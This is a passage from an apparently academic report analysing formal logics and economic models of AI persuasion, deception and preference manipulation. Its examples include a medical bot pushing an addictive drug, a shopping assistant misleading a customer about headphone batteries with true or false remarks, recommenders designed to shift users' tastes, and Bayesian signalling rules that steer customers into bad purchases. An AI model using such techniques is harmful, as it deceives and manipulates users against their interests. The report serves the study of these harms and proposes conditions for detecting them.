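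| 3 | The bot and Ann know that John counts an outcome as good exactly if he is neither in pain nor addicted | John's preferences |
| 4 | The bot knows that it recommends the drug and that John knows this | The message |
| 5 | The bot knows that John has the drug, that Ann is not hiding it yet and that John can decline to take it | John's options |
| 6 | At the next step, Ann knows that she is hiding the pills | Ann's action |
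| 7 | Ann knows that John will have the chance to take the drug | John's options |
| 8 | The bot knows that John will choose as an optimist | John's way of choosing |
| 9 | The bot knows that the drug causes addiction, and that things go badly for John exactly if he is addicted | The facts about the drug |

The proof follows John's reasoning. He learns of the recommendation (4) and concludes that the drug will cure his pain without making him addicted (1 and 2). Given what he wants (3), taking it is his only good option. He has the drug (5) and chooses as an optimist (8), so he takes it. One step later, Ann hides the pills (6), and John can only do nothing. A person's only option is always rational, so Ann has influenced him not to take the drug. This is Proposition 4. The two acts of influence don't conflict because they concern successive doses. In the formal version, John swallows one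 dose before Ann hides the pills. Proposition 5, the earlier result about malevolent deception, leaves Ann out, adds premise 9 and concerns John's belief that he can take the drug without becoming addicted.

Premises 3 and 8 describe what the bot knows about John. Without premise 3, the bot could still make him believe that the drug was safe and effective, but it would not know that he cared. The definition of influence contains the words "if j chooses rationally", so the bot could influence an optimist without knowing whether John was one. It needs premise 8 to know that he will actually take the drug. Premise 9 stipulates that addiction is bad for John even if his pain goes away, although pain relief together with addiction would be neutral on the paper's three-step scale.

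Premise 4 mistakenly uses ex ante knowledge. In EVAL, ex ante knowledge is the same in every history through a moment, so whatever anyone knows ex ante is inevitable. If either the bot or John knows ex ante that the bot will recommend the drug, the bot has no alternative. The effects of the recommendation are then inevitable too, so the bot did not deliberatively see to them. Taken literally, the premises therefore imply that the bot did not persuade John of anything. Premise 6 creates the same problem for Ann. This looks like a slip in the notation, because the paper's proof refers at this point to the bot's ex post knowledge.

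The slip is easy to correct. The bot should know ex post that it recommends the drug, and John should learn of the recommendation once the bot has made it. The corrected proof needs at least two more premises. One is that a rational John might not have taken the drug if the bot had said nothing. The other is that John already thought the bot might recommend it. If he was sure that it wouldn't, his belief about what would follow from a recommendation could be vacuous. Both premises are plausible for a medical website, but someone bringing a real case would need evidence for them.

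### Maya's purchase in EVAL

Whether a message is expected also affects what Maya believes. In the three-world example, she first finds only w1 plausible, where the headphones have a poor battery and no award. Suppose the assistant never invents awards, so it can mention one only in w2 and w3. When it mentions the award, she deletes w1 and has no plausible world left. Under EVAL, every remaining world then becomes plausible. The battery lasts in w2 and fails in w3, so she now has no belief about whether it lasts.

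| | Best plausible outcome of buying | Worst plausible outcome of buying | Leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | good (w2) | bad (w3) | neutral | buys |
| Pessimist | good (w2) | bad (w3) | neutral | leaves |

If the assistant had said nothing, Maya would have kept believing that the battery fails and left without buying, whichever type she was. So if she is an optimist and the assistant knows how she will respond, it has influenced her to buy. It has persuaded her that the headphones won an award, which is true, but not that the battery lasts. It has therefore not deceived her about the battery, malevolently or otherwise. But she has still bought a poor pair, because the remark removed the true belief that would have stopped her.

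Suppose instead that the customer starts out thinking w1 and w2 equally plausible. The same remark removes w1 and leaves w2, so the rule does not apply and she falsely believes that the battery lasts. The assistant knows this belief is false, so it has deceived her. Bonnet and colleagues write that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth, but their formula covers this case because it mentions only the resulting belief, not the sentence that produced it. Still, it seems wrong that the same true remark should deceive a customer who half expected an award but not one who doubted it. The two cases differ because the logic has only two grades of plausibility. With a full plausibility order, as in the earlier treatment of this example, both customers end up with the false belief.

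The assistant cannot influence Maya to do just anything by making her irrational, even though influence is defined with a conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. A rational choice is one that Maya considers at least as good as every other available option, and there is always such an option. Lorini and Sartor make this an axiom, and in EVAL it follows from the definition of rationality. So whatever the assistant does, there is a history in which Maya then chooses rationally, and the formula is true only if she buys in that history.

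But the conditional causes trouble in two other cases. Suppose the assistant has given Maya every reason to buy, but she gets distracted and leaves. Under the formula, it has still influenced her to buy, although she has bought nothing. Now suppose the assistant flusters her until she buys a pair she would reject by her own ranking. A rational Maya would have left, so under the formula it has not influenced her to buy, although most people would say it had. The first problem goes away if we add the condition that she in fact chooses rationally. It would be a mistake to add that the assistant knows ex ante that she will, as Proposition 3 and premise 8 do, because then no history would remain in which she chose otherwise. The second problem is harder, because EVAL cannot represent a message that damages someone's reasoning.

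EVAL also excludes persuasion that is only probable. If the assistant's remark would convince Maya in nine histories out of ten, the assistant does not see to it that she believes. If her reaction is already settled but the assistant is only 90% sure what it will be, the assistant may see to it that she believes, but it does not know this. The chatbot in the experiment on sponsored books could not have known which people would choose the book it argued for, so on EVAL's definition it need not have persuaded any of them. The definition is too strict to use as a general test because it excludes the best-documented cases of commercial persuasion by AI. It is better suited to stating what a complete proof would have to show. A weaker definition could require only that the assistant believes its message will work and that the message does work.

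### Rival definitions

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, in *Persuasive Argumentation and Epistemic Attitudes*, define persuasion by how the hearer evaluates an argument. They represent a debate as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. A hearer accepts an argument if she rejects all its attackers, and rejects it if she accepts at least one of them. Some networks allow more than one consistent set of verdicts, so an argument can have any of six standings, from strong acceptance to strong rejection. A speaker persuades her if the argument at issue has the standing he wanted after he has spoken, regardless of what she does next.

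Their example is a murder suspect being questioned by a detective. Witnesses saw him near the scene with a bloody knife. He can say that he has an identical twin who is a known criminal, or that he works at a butcher's shop. The detective doesn't know that the twin was in Venice that night, so if he mentions the twin, she accepts that he is innocent. She does know that he lost the butcher's job a week ago, so if he mentions the shop, he fails to persuade her, and in their model nothing he can say afterwards will help. He wrongly believes that she hasn't heard he lost the job, so the shop looks like a good alibi to him.

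Unlike EVAL, this account can represent the possibility that Maya might accept "these are worth buying" only because she has never heard the argument against them. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also prove that an argument the speaker expects to work will work even if the hearer has other arguments he doesn't know about, provided that those do not attack what he expects her to hold. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes such beliefs as good enough to guarantee success, so EVAL is stricter than it needs to be in requiring knowledge. The argument account is too lenient in another respect, because it does not require the speaker to have made any difference. A suspect whom the detective already thought innocent would count as persuading her even if he said nothing.

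Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, object to deliberative STIT. If a driver crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance and unintentionally kills someone, deliberative STIT implies that he deliberatively saw to the death, because it was avoidable and followed from his choice. Their logic has a separate operator for deliberate effects, and an agent can deliberately bring about a whole without deliberately bringing about each part. Persuasion is then a deliberate effect on what someone believes. A year later, both co-wrote EVAL, which returns to deliberative STIT but puts a knowledge operator in front of it. This answers the objection only for a driver who did not foresee the death. One who foresaw it but did not want it still knowingly saw to it. Likewise, an assistant that praised a pair's colour, knowing that Maya would also conclude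 that the battery was good, would persuade her of both things in EVAL. On Leturc and Bonnet's definition, it would persuade her only of what it deliberately aimed at.

All these definitions leave the listener rather passive. In *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) instead give her a theory of the speaker. The principle is named after an Assyrian king whose annals turned the burning of a grain field into the conquest of a territory. The exaggerations were enormous but always started from something real, so a historian can ask what the least impressive event behind each one might have been. Formally, the listener has a relation that links each true state to the states the speaker might claim when it holds. When she hears a claim, she concludes that the truth is one of the states linked to it. If Maya knows that this assistant describes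 any battery over six hours as lasting all day, she can infer from that description that the battery lasts more than six hours. The paper suggests modelling AI systems as speakers of this kind. It also considers speakers who give the listener a false relation, as a conjurer does when he lets the audience think he is cheating in one way while he cheats in another.

Other logicians measure persuasion by degrees. Budzyńska and Kacprzak (2010), in *Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion*, build on a logic that defines the strength of an agent's belief as the fraction of scenarios, among those the agent considers possible, in which the belief is true. They also make the effect of a message depend on the hearer's trust in the speaker. A trusting hearer accepts the message, an indifferent one ignores it, and a distrustful one believes the opposite.

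In the paper's example, a safe opens only with the right two of five numbered keys. A man holds the right pair, keys 3 and 5, but doesn't know it. There are ten possible pairs, so he gives himself a 1 in 10 chance. A woman who holds the other three wants his key 3. She tells him, falsely, that the safe needs one odd key and one even key, and offers him key 2 in exchange.

| His attitude to her | His estimate at first | After her claim | After an exchange |
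|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts her | 1/10 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Indifferent | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Distrusts her | 1/10 | 1/4 | 0 |

If he trusts her, the exchange raises his estimate of his chance of opening the safe from zero to 1 in 6, even though he has just given away one of the keys he needed. He never believes that he has the right pair. EVAL would represent her as having persuaded him of the false rule about odd and even keys, but it would not represent his growing confidence that he could open the safe. Much of what a shopping assistant does may raise confidence without producing belief, since a customer can buy headphones while thinking only that the battery is probably all right.

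Graded logics also have software. The Perseus program, described in *Model checking of persuasion in multi-agent systems*, takes a model of agents and checks whether a formula about degrees of belief is true in it. It can also search for values that would make the formula true. For EVAL, Bonnet and colleagues prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas that hold in every model. They conjecture that the memory a program needs to decide whether a formula can be true grows at most polynomially with the formula's length.

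They list graded belief as future work, and *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) offers one way to grade beliefs without probabilities. It measures the strength of a belief by how many pieces of information an agent could lose and still deduce it. If Maya read in two independent reviews that the battery was poor, she could lose either one and keep the belief. A version of EVAL with such grades could distinguish her from a customer who had read only one review and would be easier to talk out of a true belief.

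## What makes a choice count as against the user's interests?

A rational user in EVAL picks the option she believes will turn out best, so she never knowingly picks an option she likes less. It is therefore puzzling how anyone could persuade her to act against her preferences.

Maya can still make a bad purchase in several ways. She may have a false belief about the battery, or she may have no belief about it and buy, for example, because she is an optimist and it might last. She may reason badly because the assistant has flustered her. Or the assistant may have changed her preferences, so that she now wants something she would once have turned down.

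Someone who only sees her buy cannot tell these cases apart. Economists often treat a choice as revealing a preference, but if whatever she chooses is by definition what she prefers, she can't choose against her preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour without first making some normative assumptions. The purchase might be a mistake by someone who wants a long-lasting battery, or a sensible choice by someone who doesn't care about batteries.

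### Four standards

The simplest standard is what Maya prefers now, which makes her the judge of her own interests. At the checkout she prefers buying to leaving, so the assistant has done her no harm if that preference is the one that counts. But the purchase is bad if her preferences among outcomes count instead, because she ends up with a pair that does not last.

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) separates the two formally. Each agent in its logic ranks worlds by plausibility and, independently, by desirability. A plain preference depends on all the worlds the agent cannot rule out, while a "realistic" preference depends only on the most plausible ones. The lie about the battery gives Maya a realistic preference for buying because it changes which worlds she finds most plausible. It doesn't change how desirable she finds any outcome.

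The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a related distinction in 1963, which Liu quotes in *Changing for the Better* (2008). A man may prefer claret to hock because his doctor has told him it is better for his stomach, or because he likes it more. In the first case his preference has a reason, and he might drop it if the doctor turned out to be wrong. Von Wright set aside preferences that have reasons, but Liu studies how they depend on a person's priorities and beliefs. Maya's preference for this pair also has reasons. The assistant could produce it by misinforming her about the battery, or by convincing her that sound matters more than battery life.

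EVAL uses preferences among outcomes, which classify the lie correctly but work less well for people who want something and wish they didn't. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes an experiment in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. An assistant that helped one of these people get around her limit would give her what she wanted at that moment.

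A second standard is what the user would prefer if she had all the facts, enough time to think and nobody pressuring her. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields identify a person's interests with these idealised preferences. The standard explains what is wrong with the lie and also covers the customer who buys because she is flustered. But full information can make a good choice unappealing. Someone who knew everything about a detective novel would know who the murderer was and might no longer want to read it, yet a bookseller who recommends it to a new reader does her no harm. The usual fix is to ask what the informed reader would want for her uninformed self.

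Franklin and colleagues raise a harder problem: choosing these conditions already expresses a preference about preferences. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge when they are emotional and caught up in events. It is not obvious why what such a person would want when calm and fully informed should override what she wants in those moments.

Later regret is a third standard. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes measuring how dissatisfied a person would be with a whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end of it, and forbidding AI systems from exceeding a set level of dissatisfaction. Maya will regret her purchase on the first long journey, and a researcher could find that out by asking her. But people often come to value a thing more because they chose it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with, so a customer with a poor pair may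 come to like it. She may also regret the best purchase available to her because a better model came out a week later. She may feel differently after a month than after a year, so someone has to choose when to ask.

The fourth standard is an objective account of well-being, which lists things that are good for a person whether or not she wants them, such as health and friendship. It is most persuasive when applied to people who have learned to want too little. Kanwal and Tran cite scholarship on how unequal power between men and women, or between racial groups, shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to speak up for themselves. The proof about John and the painkiller also relies on an objective standard when it stipulates that addiction is bad for him even if his pain goes away.

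Under this standard, even a well-informed choice can count as against the user's interests. Suppose Maya knows that loud music will damage her hearing and thinks it is worth it. An assistant that truthfully tells her which headphones are loudest would then be persuading her against her interests. Someone also has to write the list of what is good for her, and a company that sells headphones would be poorly suited to do so.

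| Standard | Why Maya's purchase is bad | What the assistant must know to see this |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences among outcomes | She dislikes paying for a pair that doesn't last | Her ranking and the test results |
| Informed preferences | She would leave if she saw the test results | The same, and how she would reason with all the relevant facts |
| Later regret | She will wish she had not bought it | How her preferences will develop |
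| Objective well-being | The money would have done her more good elsewhere | What is good for people, and her circumstances |

An assistant that knows Maya's preferences and has the test results can apply the first standard and, in a case this simple, the second. To apply the regret standard, it would have to predict whether she will regret her choice. The objective standard requires a theory of what is good for people, which the assistant could not get from any amount of data about her wishes.

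Maya told the assistant what she wanted, but many recommender systems mainly track what their users do. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media. A post's score is the probability that the user will like it, plus three times the probability that she will comment, ten times the probability that she will share it, and four times the expected viewing time, minus penalties for things like clickbait. The formula has no term for whether she would be glad to have seen the post.

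Brown imagines a person who skips one video and stays on another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video, hated it, or been talking to his spouse. Or it may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, or even though he thinks such videos waste his time and would rather see the first kind, or something different from both. The system cannot rule out any of these six possibilities, and he ranks the videos differently in different ones. By the possible-worlds definition, the system therefore does not know his preferences, however well it predicts his next click. Asking him would help, though people sometimes misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can affect the answer.

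### EVAL's harm clause

Malevolent deception, in EVAL, adds the persuader's belief that things will go badly for the user if she believes φ:

BᵢX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ)

The arrow is a material conditional, so it is true whenever its second part is true, even if the belief φ causes none of the harm.

Suppose a customer wants only to keep her job and dislikes only moving house. The assistant has read her email and believes that she will lose the job and have to move. It tells her, falsely, that blue is the most popular colour for headphones, and she believes it. The formula classifies this as malevolent deception. If the assistant had expected her to keep both her job and her home, the formula would classify the same lie as benevolent, so the verdict depends on the assistant's expectations about her job and home rather than on the lie.

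The clause also doesn't mention a choice or whether the user had a better option. A stronger condition can include both. The one in the table is new to this report and combines operators that Bonnet and colleagues define. The system i persuades the user j to choose a against her interests when, for some belief φ and some other option b, all six lines are true. The symbol ◇ means "in at least one history through the present moment".

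| No. | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i persuades j that φ | Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ[i:dstit]X Bⱼφ |
| 2 | i knows that j will choose a if she believes φ and chooses rationally | KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX((Bⱼφ ∧ Ratⱼ) → choose(aⱼ)) |
| 3 | i knows that j might have lacked this belief and rationally chosen something else | Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ◇X(¬Bⱼφ ∧ Ratⱼ ∧ ¬choose(aⱼ)) |
| 4 | i knows that things will go badly for j if she chooses a | KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(choose(aⱼ) → badⱼ) |
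| 5 | i knows that j can choose b and that b will not go badly | KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(◇choose(bⱼ) ∧ □(choose(bⱼ) → ¬badⱼ)) |
| 6 | j does choose rationally | X Ratⱼ |

The first three lines imply that i influences j to choose a, as EVAL defines influence. By line 1, Maya will believe φ once the assistant has spoken, and by line 2 she will then choose a if she is rational. By line 3, a rational Maya might have done something else if the assistant had acted differently. By line 6 she is rational, so she chooses a, and by line 4 the result is bad. Line 5 excludes the case of the customer who is about to lose her job and home. Things will go badly for her whatever she buys, so she has no better option, and the lie about the colour no longer counts.

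The lie about the battery satisfies all six lines of the new condition, with leaving as option b. So does the true remark about the award, if Maya is an optimist who believed there was no award. Under EVAL, that remark is not deception about the battery, but under the new condition it is persuasion against her interests. In both cases the assistant must know her preferences, because it would not know from the test results alone that the purchase was bad for her.

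One weakness of the condition is that it may hold for a belief that made no difference to the user's choice. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the battery lasts and that the colour is rare. Both claims are false, and she buys only because she believes the colour is rare. If the assistant's only alternative was silence, the six lines may all be true with the belief about the battery as φ. Excluding this case requires asking what she would have done if the assistant had mentioned only the colour, with everything else held fixed, and EVAL has no operator for such counterfactuals.

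The condition also uses EVAL's three-step scale, so line 4 is false if the assistant steers a customer from a good pair to a mediocre one that counts as neutral. With a finer scale, "worse than b" could replace "bad".

The six lines describe a system that knows it is doing harm. Other systems do not satisfy line 4 even though the purchase is in fact bad. Suppose an assistant has no data on the battery and praises it anyway because praise sells headphones. It considers both a good and a bad outcome plausible, so it is reckless in roughly the ordinary sense. An assistant that relied on a false figure from the manufacturer believes the purchase will go well, so it harms the user unwittingly. EVAL's own clause for recklessness would not distinguish these two assistants, because neither knows how the purchase will turn out. EVAL also has no operator for what a system ought to have checked, so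 it cannot express negligence.

### When the system changes what she wants

EVAL keeps each person's ranking of histories fixed, because when someone acts, the update rule copies the value of every remaining history into the new model. An assistant in EVAL can therefore change what Maya believes about the headphones but cannot make her want them. A modeller could get around this by giving a good value to a history in which the assistant changes her tastes and then satisfies them, but the modeller would then be deciding in advance that her later tastes are the ones that count.

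Von Wright left changes of preference out of his logic as well. Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu added them with an operation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M* calls a preference upgrade. The formula [♯F]G means that G is true after an upgrade in favor of F. The upgrade deletes every link by which the agent ranks a world without F at least as high as a world with F, and it changes nothing else, including what she knows. Reduction axioms like those for announcements then translate any statement about the result into a statement about her knowledge and preferences before the upgrade.

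Lorini defines two stronger operations. Radical desire revision places every world with F above every world without it. Conservative desire revision only moves the least desirable worlds without F to the bottom. Suppose Maya most wants a better pair of headphones from another shop, then no headphones, and least wants this pair, which she knows has a poor battery. Let F be "Maya has this pair".

| | Her ranking of the three outcomes |
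|---|---|
| Before | better pair, no headphones, this pair |
| After a preference upgrade | better pair above no headphones; this pair unranked against either |
| After conservative desire revision | better pair, this pair, no headphones |
| After radical desire revision | this pair, better pair, no headphones |

The preference upgrade removes her objection to this pair without making her want it. If she had been indifferent between this pair and no headphones, the same upgrade would have made her strictly prefer this pair. After conservative revision she buys it only if she can't get the better one, and after radical revision she buys it even if she can. She never holds a false belief, and her choice is rational.

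Buying this pair is the worst option in Maya's original ranking and the best in her ranking after radical revision. If we judge the purchase by the later ranking, a company can justify any sale by first creating the desire for it. If we judge by the earlier one, a friend who taught Maya to love opera, which she would once have paid to avoid, has led her to act against her interests.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether AI systems should serve people's past, current or future selves. In their model, a reward function scores outcomes for a person, and the AI's actions can change which function she has. Her earlier and later functions may therefore score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system and conclude that each may either permit undesirable influence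 or be too risk-averse to be practical. One cautious objective allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function in the model. This would forbid selling Maya the headphones, but also the opera lessons. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the system would probably be told to do nothing much of the time.

*Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender designed to lead a user towards liking an item that the platform has chosen in advance. In the paper's example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the platform wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. The system first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator*, *Avatar* and *Titanic*, so that no step is far from what he already likes. It also estimates how open each user is to influence, and can move faster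 with those who are more open. The tests used a simulated evaluator instead of live users and assumed that people accept every recommendation, so they don't show that a real Eric would come to like romances. Even if he did enjoy *The Notebook*, he might have discovered a taste he already had.

A change in a platform can also be mistaken for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect lasted after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Someone who measured only users' behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had persuaded them or changed their tastes.

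### Preferences about preferences

One proposal is to let people decide which changes in their own preferences they welcome. Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A person with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes something but dislikes liking it. People also have views about how their preferences should change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by practice but not through subliminal messages.

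Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this idea to recommenders. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that treated every shift in taste as damage would prevent a change he wants. They suggest that a recommender able to foresee how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for the user's consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Maya might agree to learn to hear the difference between good and mediocre sound, but refuse to be made to crave a brand. This approach gives better answers than always favouring the earlier or the later self, since it permits the opera lessons if she wanted to like opera and forbids creating a desire she would have refused.

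Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into constraints on what a system may do. One limits how far it may move a person's preferences:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under the system], E[θₜ under a baseline])

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, E for the average over the ways things might go, and d for a measure of distance. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The system must keep both Δ(t) at each time and its sum over time below fixed limits. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each time as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far her preferences have moved from the baseline by time t. That limit therefore allows a sudden jump that stays within it but rules out a slow drift that goes beyond it. Because the formula compares averages, it might also allow a system that was equally likely to push her in either of two opposite directions.

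Another constraint is that the expected factual error must not increase in any belief on which the user's preferences depend. This constraint handles the remark about the award well. The remark corrects one of Maya's beliefs but makes another less accurate, so it fails the test even though everything the assistant said was true. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and the limits open, and they acknowledge that setting them involves judgements about which changes are improvements.

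Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the most serious objection to relying on meta-preferences, which is that a recommender could first influence a user's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her approval. They allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but a system could try to influence those too. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a person's faint wish that she didn't enjoy pop music is not a request to be kept from hearing it.

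A system can also distort meta-preferences unintentionally. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because of where she lives. Her new resolve about what sort of person to be would then rest on a false belief about herself, and a recommender that respected it would be acting on that mistake. Brown proposes that recommenders explain their recommendations and give users more control over them.

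*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations so that their innate preferences don't change too much. Such a person has a preference about how her preferences change. A recommender that learned only from clicks would record the same skip whether she was protecting her preferences or disliked the item.

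## Can true information lead a careful user to a choice that is bad for her?

Maya did not ask why the assistant had mentioned the award. If she had known that it mentions awards whenever a battery is poor, hearing about this one would have put her off. A careful user might protect herself by learning how an assistant chooses what to say and allowing for it every time. Economists have shown that such a user does not lose on average, but that a seller can still steer her into particular purchases that are bad for her without saying anything false.

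*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model. A sender wants a receiver to take a certain action and can influence her only through information, not through payments or threats. Both start with the same prior, the probability they give to each possible state of the world before any message. The sender then commits to a signalling rule, which fixes how likely each message is in each state, and the receiver knows this rule. When the message arrives, she uses Bayes' theorem to calculate her posterior, the probability she now gives to each state, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her.

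Partial information of this kind can be good for everyone. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of Google reducing congestion by telling drivers only roughly how bad the traffic is. It defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. In the terms used so far, that is influence through beliefs, and a change in probability is enough to count as persuasion.

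### A test that unsuitable headphones pass half the time

Suppose a pair of headphones suits one in three customers like Maya. Buying is worth +1 to her if the pair suits her and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving is worth 0. With no advice, buying has an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so she leaves. She will buy if the chance that the pair suits her is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the sender wants.)

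The assistant offers her a short fitting test, reports the result truthfully and recommends the pair if it passes. It can choose how demanding the test is. The best test for the seller is one that suitable pairs always pass and unsuitable pairs pass half the time. If the pair passes, Maya calculates:

P(suits | passes) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2

So she buys. The pair suits 100 out of 300 customers like her, and all 100 get a pass and buy. Of the other 200, 100 also get a pass and buy. Maya therefore buys with probability 2/3, and half of those purchases are bad.

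| Test | Chance that the pair suits her, if it passes | Chance that she buys | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0 | 0 |
| Only suitable pairs pass | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Suitable pairs and half of unsuitable pairs pass | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Every pair passes | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The seller's favourite test leaves Maya no better off than she would be with no advice. She would gain 1/3 from a test that revealed everything.

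No other test would make Maya buy more often. A Bayesian's posteriors must average to her prior, a requirement Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here Maya's posterior is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to her prior of 1/3. She buys only when her posterior is at least 1/2, so if she bought more than two thirds of the time, the average would exceed 1/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors with the right average, some signalling rule produces it. A seller can therefore ignore wording and work out which of these distributions would bring the most sales.

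"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and must report all the results to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

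In both examples, the person who declines is certain she is right to. If the fitting test ever failed a suitable pair, the seller could pass that pair instead, which would add a sale and make a pass stronger evidence that a pair is suitable. The person who accepts is only just willing to, because if she were surer than she needed to be, the seller could let a few more unsuitable pairs through. Advice helps the seller only when the customer would decline without it. If the pair suited 60% of customers, Maya would buy without advice, and the assistant could do no better than to say nothing.

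### Why she cannot expect to lose by listening

Maya's expected payoff never falls below zero in the table, and the reason is general. She could always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it. Write m for a message, a for an action and u(a) for her payoff from it. Then:

Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ Σₘ P(m) · E[u(a) | m] = maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side is her expected payoff if she listens and chooses the best action after each message. The middle is her expected payoff if she has to pick one action for all messages, which can't be higher. The right side is her expected payoff with no message, and it equals the middle because her posteriors average to her prior. So a Bayesian who knows the rule cannot expect to lose from listening, whatever the sender wants.

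This covers only the average over all the messages she might receive. Out of 300 customers, 100 go home with an unsuitable pair and would have kept their money if the assistant had said nothing. The gains of another 100 customers cancel their losses in the average. Whether the advice harmed Maya may therefore depend on whether we are judging the policy or her particular purchase.

It is also unclear whether the assistant knowingly harmed Maya. If it learns only the result of the test, it gives a pair that passes a one-in-two chance of suiting her, just as she does. It knows that about a third of its customers will make a bad purchase but not which ones, so it doesn't meet the stronger condition proposed earlier, which requires the system to know that this particular purchase will go badly. Now suppose the assistant knows which pairs suit her and tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend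 an unsuitable one. The customers' beliefs, purchases and payoffs are the same, but this assistant knows about each bad purchase when it makes the recommendation. A definition that depends on knowledge would therefore let a company avoid the charge by having its assistant run the crude test and learn nothing more. This is a good reason to want a separate notion of recklessness that covers systems that know some customers will be harmed but not which ones.

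The proof also assumes that Maya's prior is correct. Suppose she thinks the pair suits two customers in five, when it actually suits one in three. She still wouldn't buy without advice. But the assistant can now let two thirds of unsuitable pairs pass, and she will still calculate that a pair that passes has an even chance of suiting her. She buys seven times in nine and loses 1/9 on average, even though she knows the rule and applies Bayes' theorem correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow think a shared prior is a natural assumption when the question is how well a product matches one customer's taste, but less natural when it is about the product's overall quality. Even on matters of taste, though, an assistant that has watched thousands of similar customers may know the odds better than she does.

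They remark that if persuasion systematically harms real receivers, limited rationality may be the cause. A wrong prior or ignorance of the rule would also cause such harm.

### Holding the seller to the rule

The assistant's advantage depends on its being unable to break its own rule. Suppose it could secretly report a pass for a pair that had failed. It would always have an incentive to do so, since it earns a commission only if it makes a sale. Maya would expect this and learn nothing from a pass, so she would leave. The assistant would then sell nothing, which is worse for it than complete honesty.

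Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment with cases where something other than the sender enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers who want to publish a clinical trial in a leading journal must register its design before enrolling anyone. When a software company offers a free trial, the customer sees the result for herself. A weaker assumption can also be enough. A sender that is free to hide some or all of the results can do as well as one that must report them, provided that the receiver knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports. For example, if the assistant stayed silent after the fitting test, Maya would assume the pair had failed.

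They also prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same receiver. So a seller could sell this pair to at most two thirds of customers like Maya if they reason correctly about the seller. A shopping assistant that sold it to 90% of them would have to be benefiting from some mistake they make.

Sellers sometimes gain by being frank. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of product information, a car salesman tells some buyers that a car isn't for them, which makes his praise more credible to everyone else. His best strategy leaves the remaining buyers only just willing to buy, and the firm gets all the benefit of the information.

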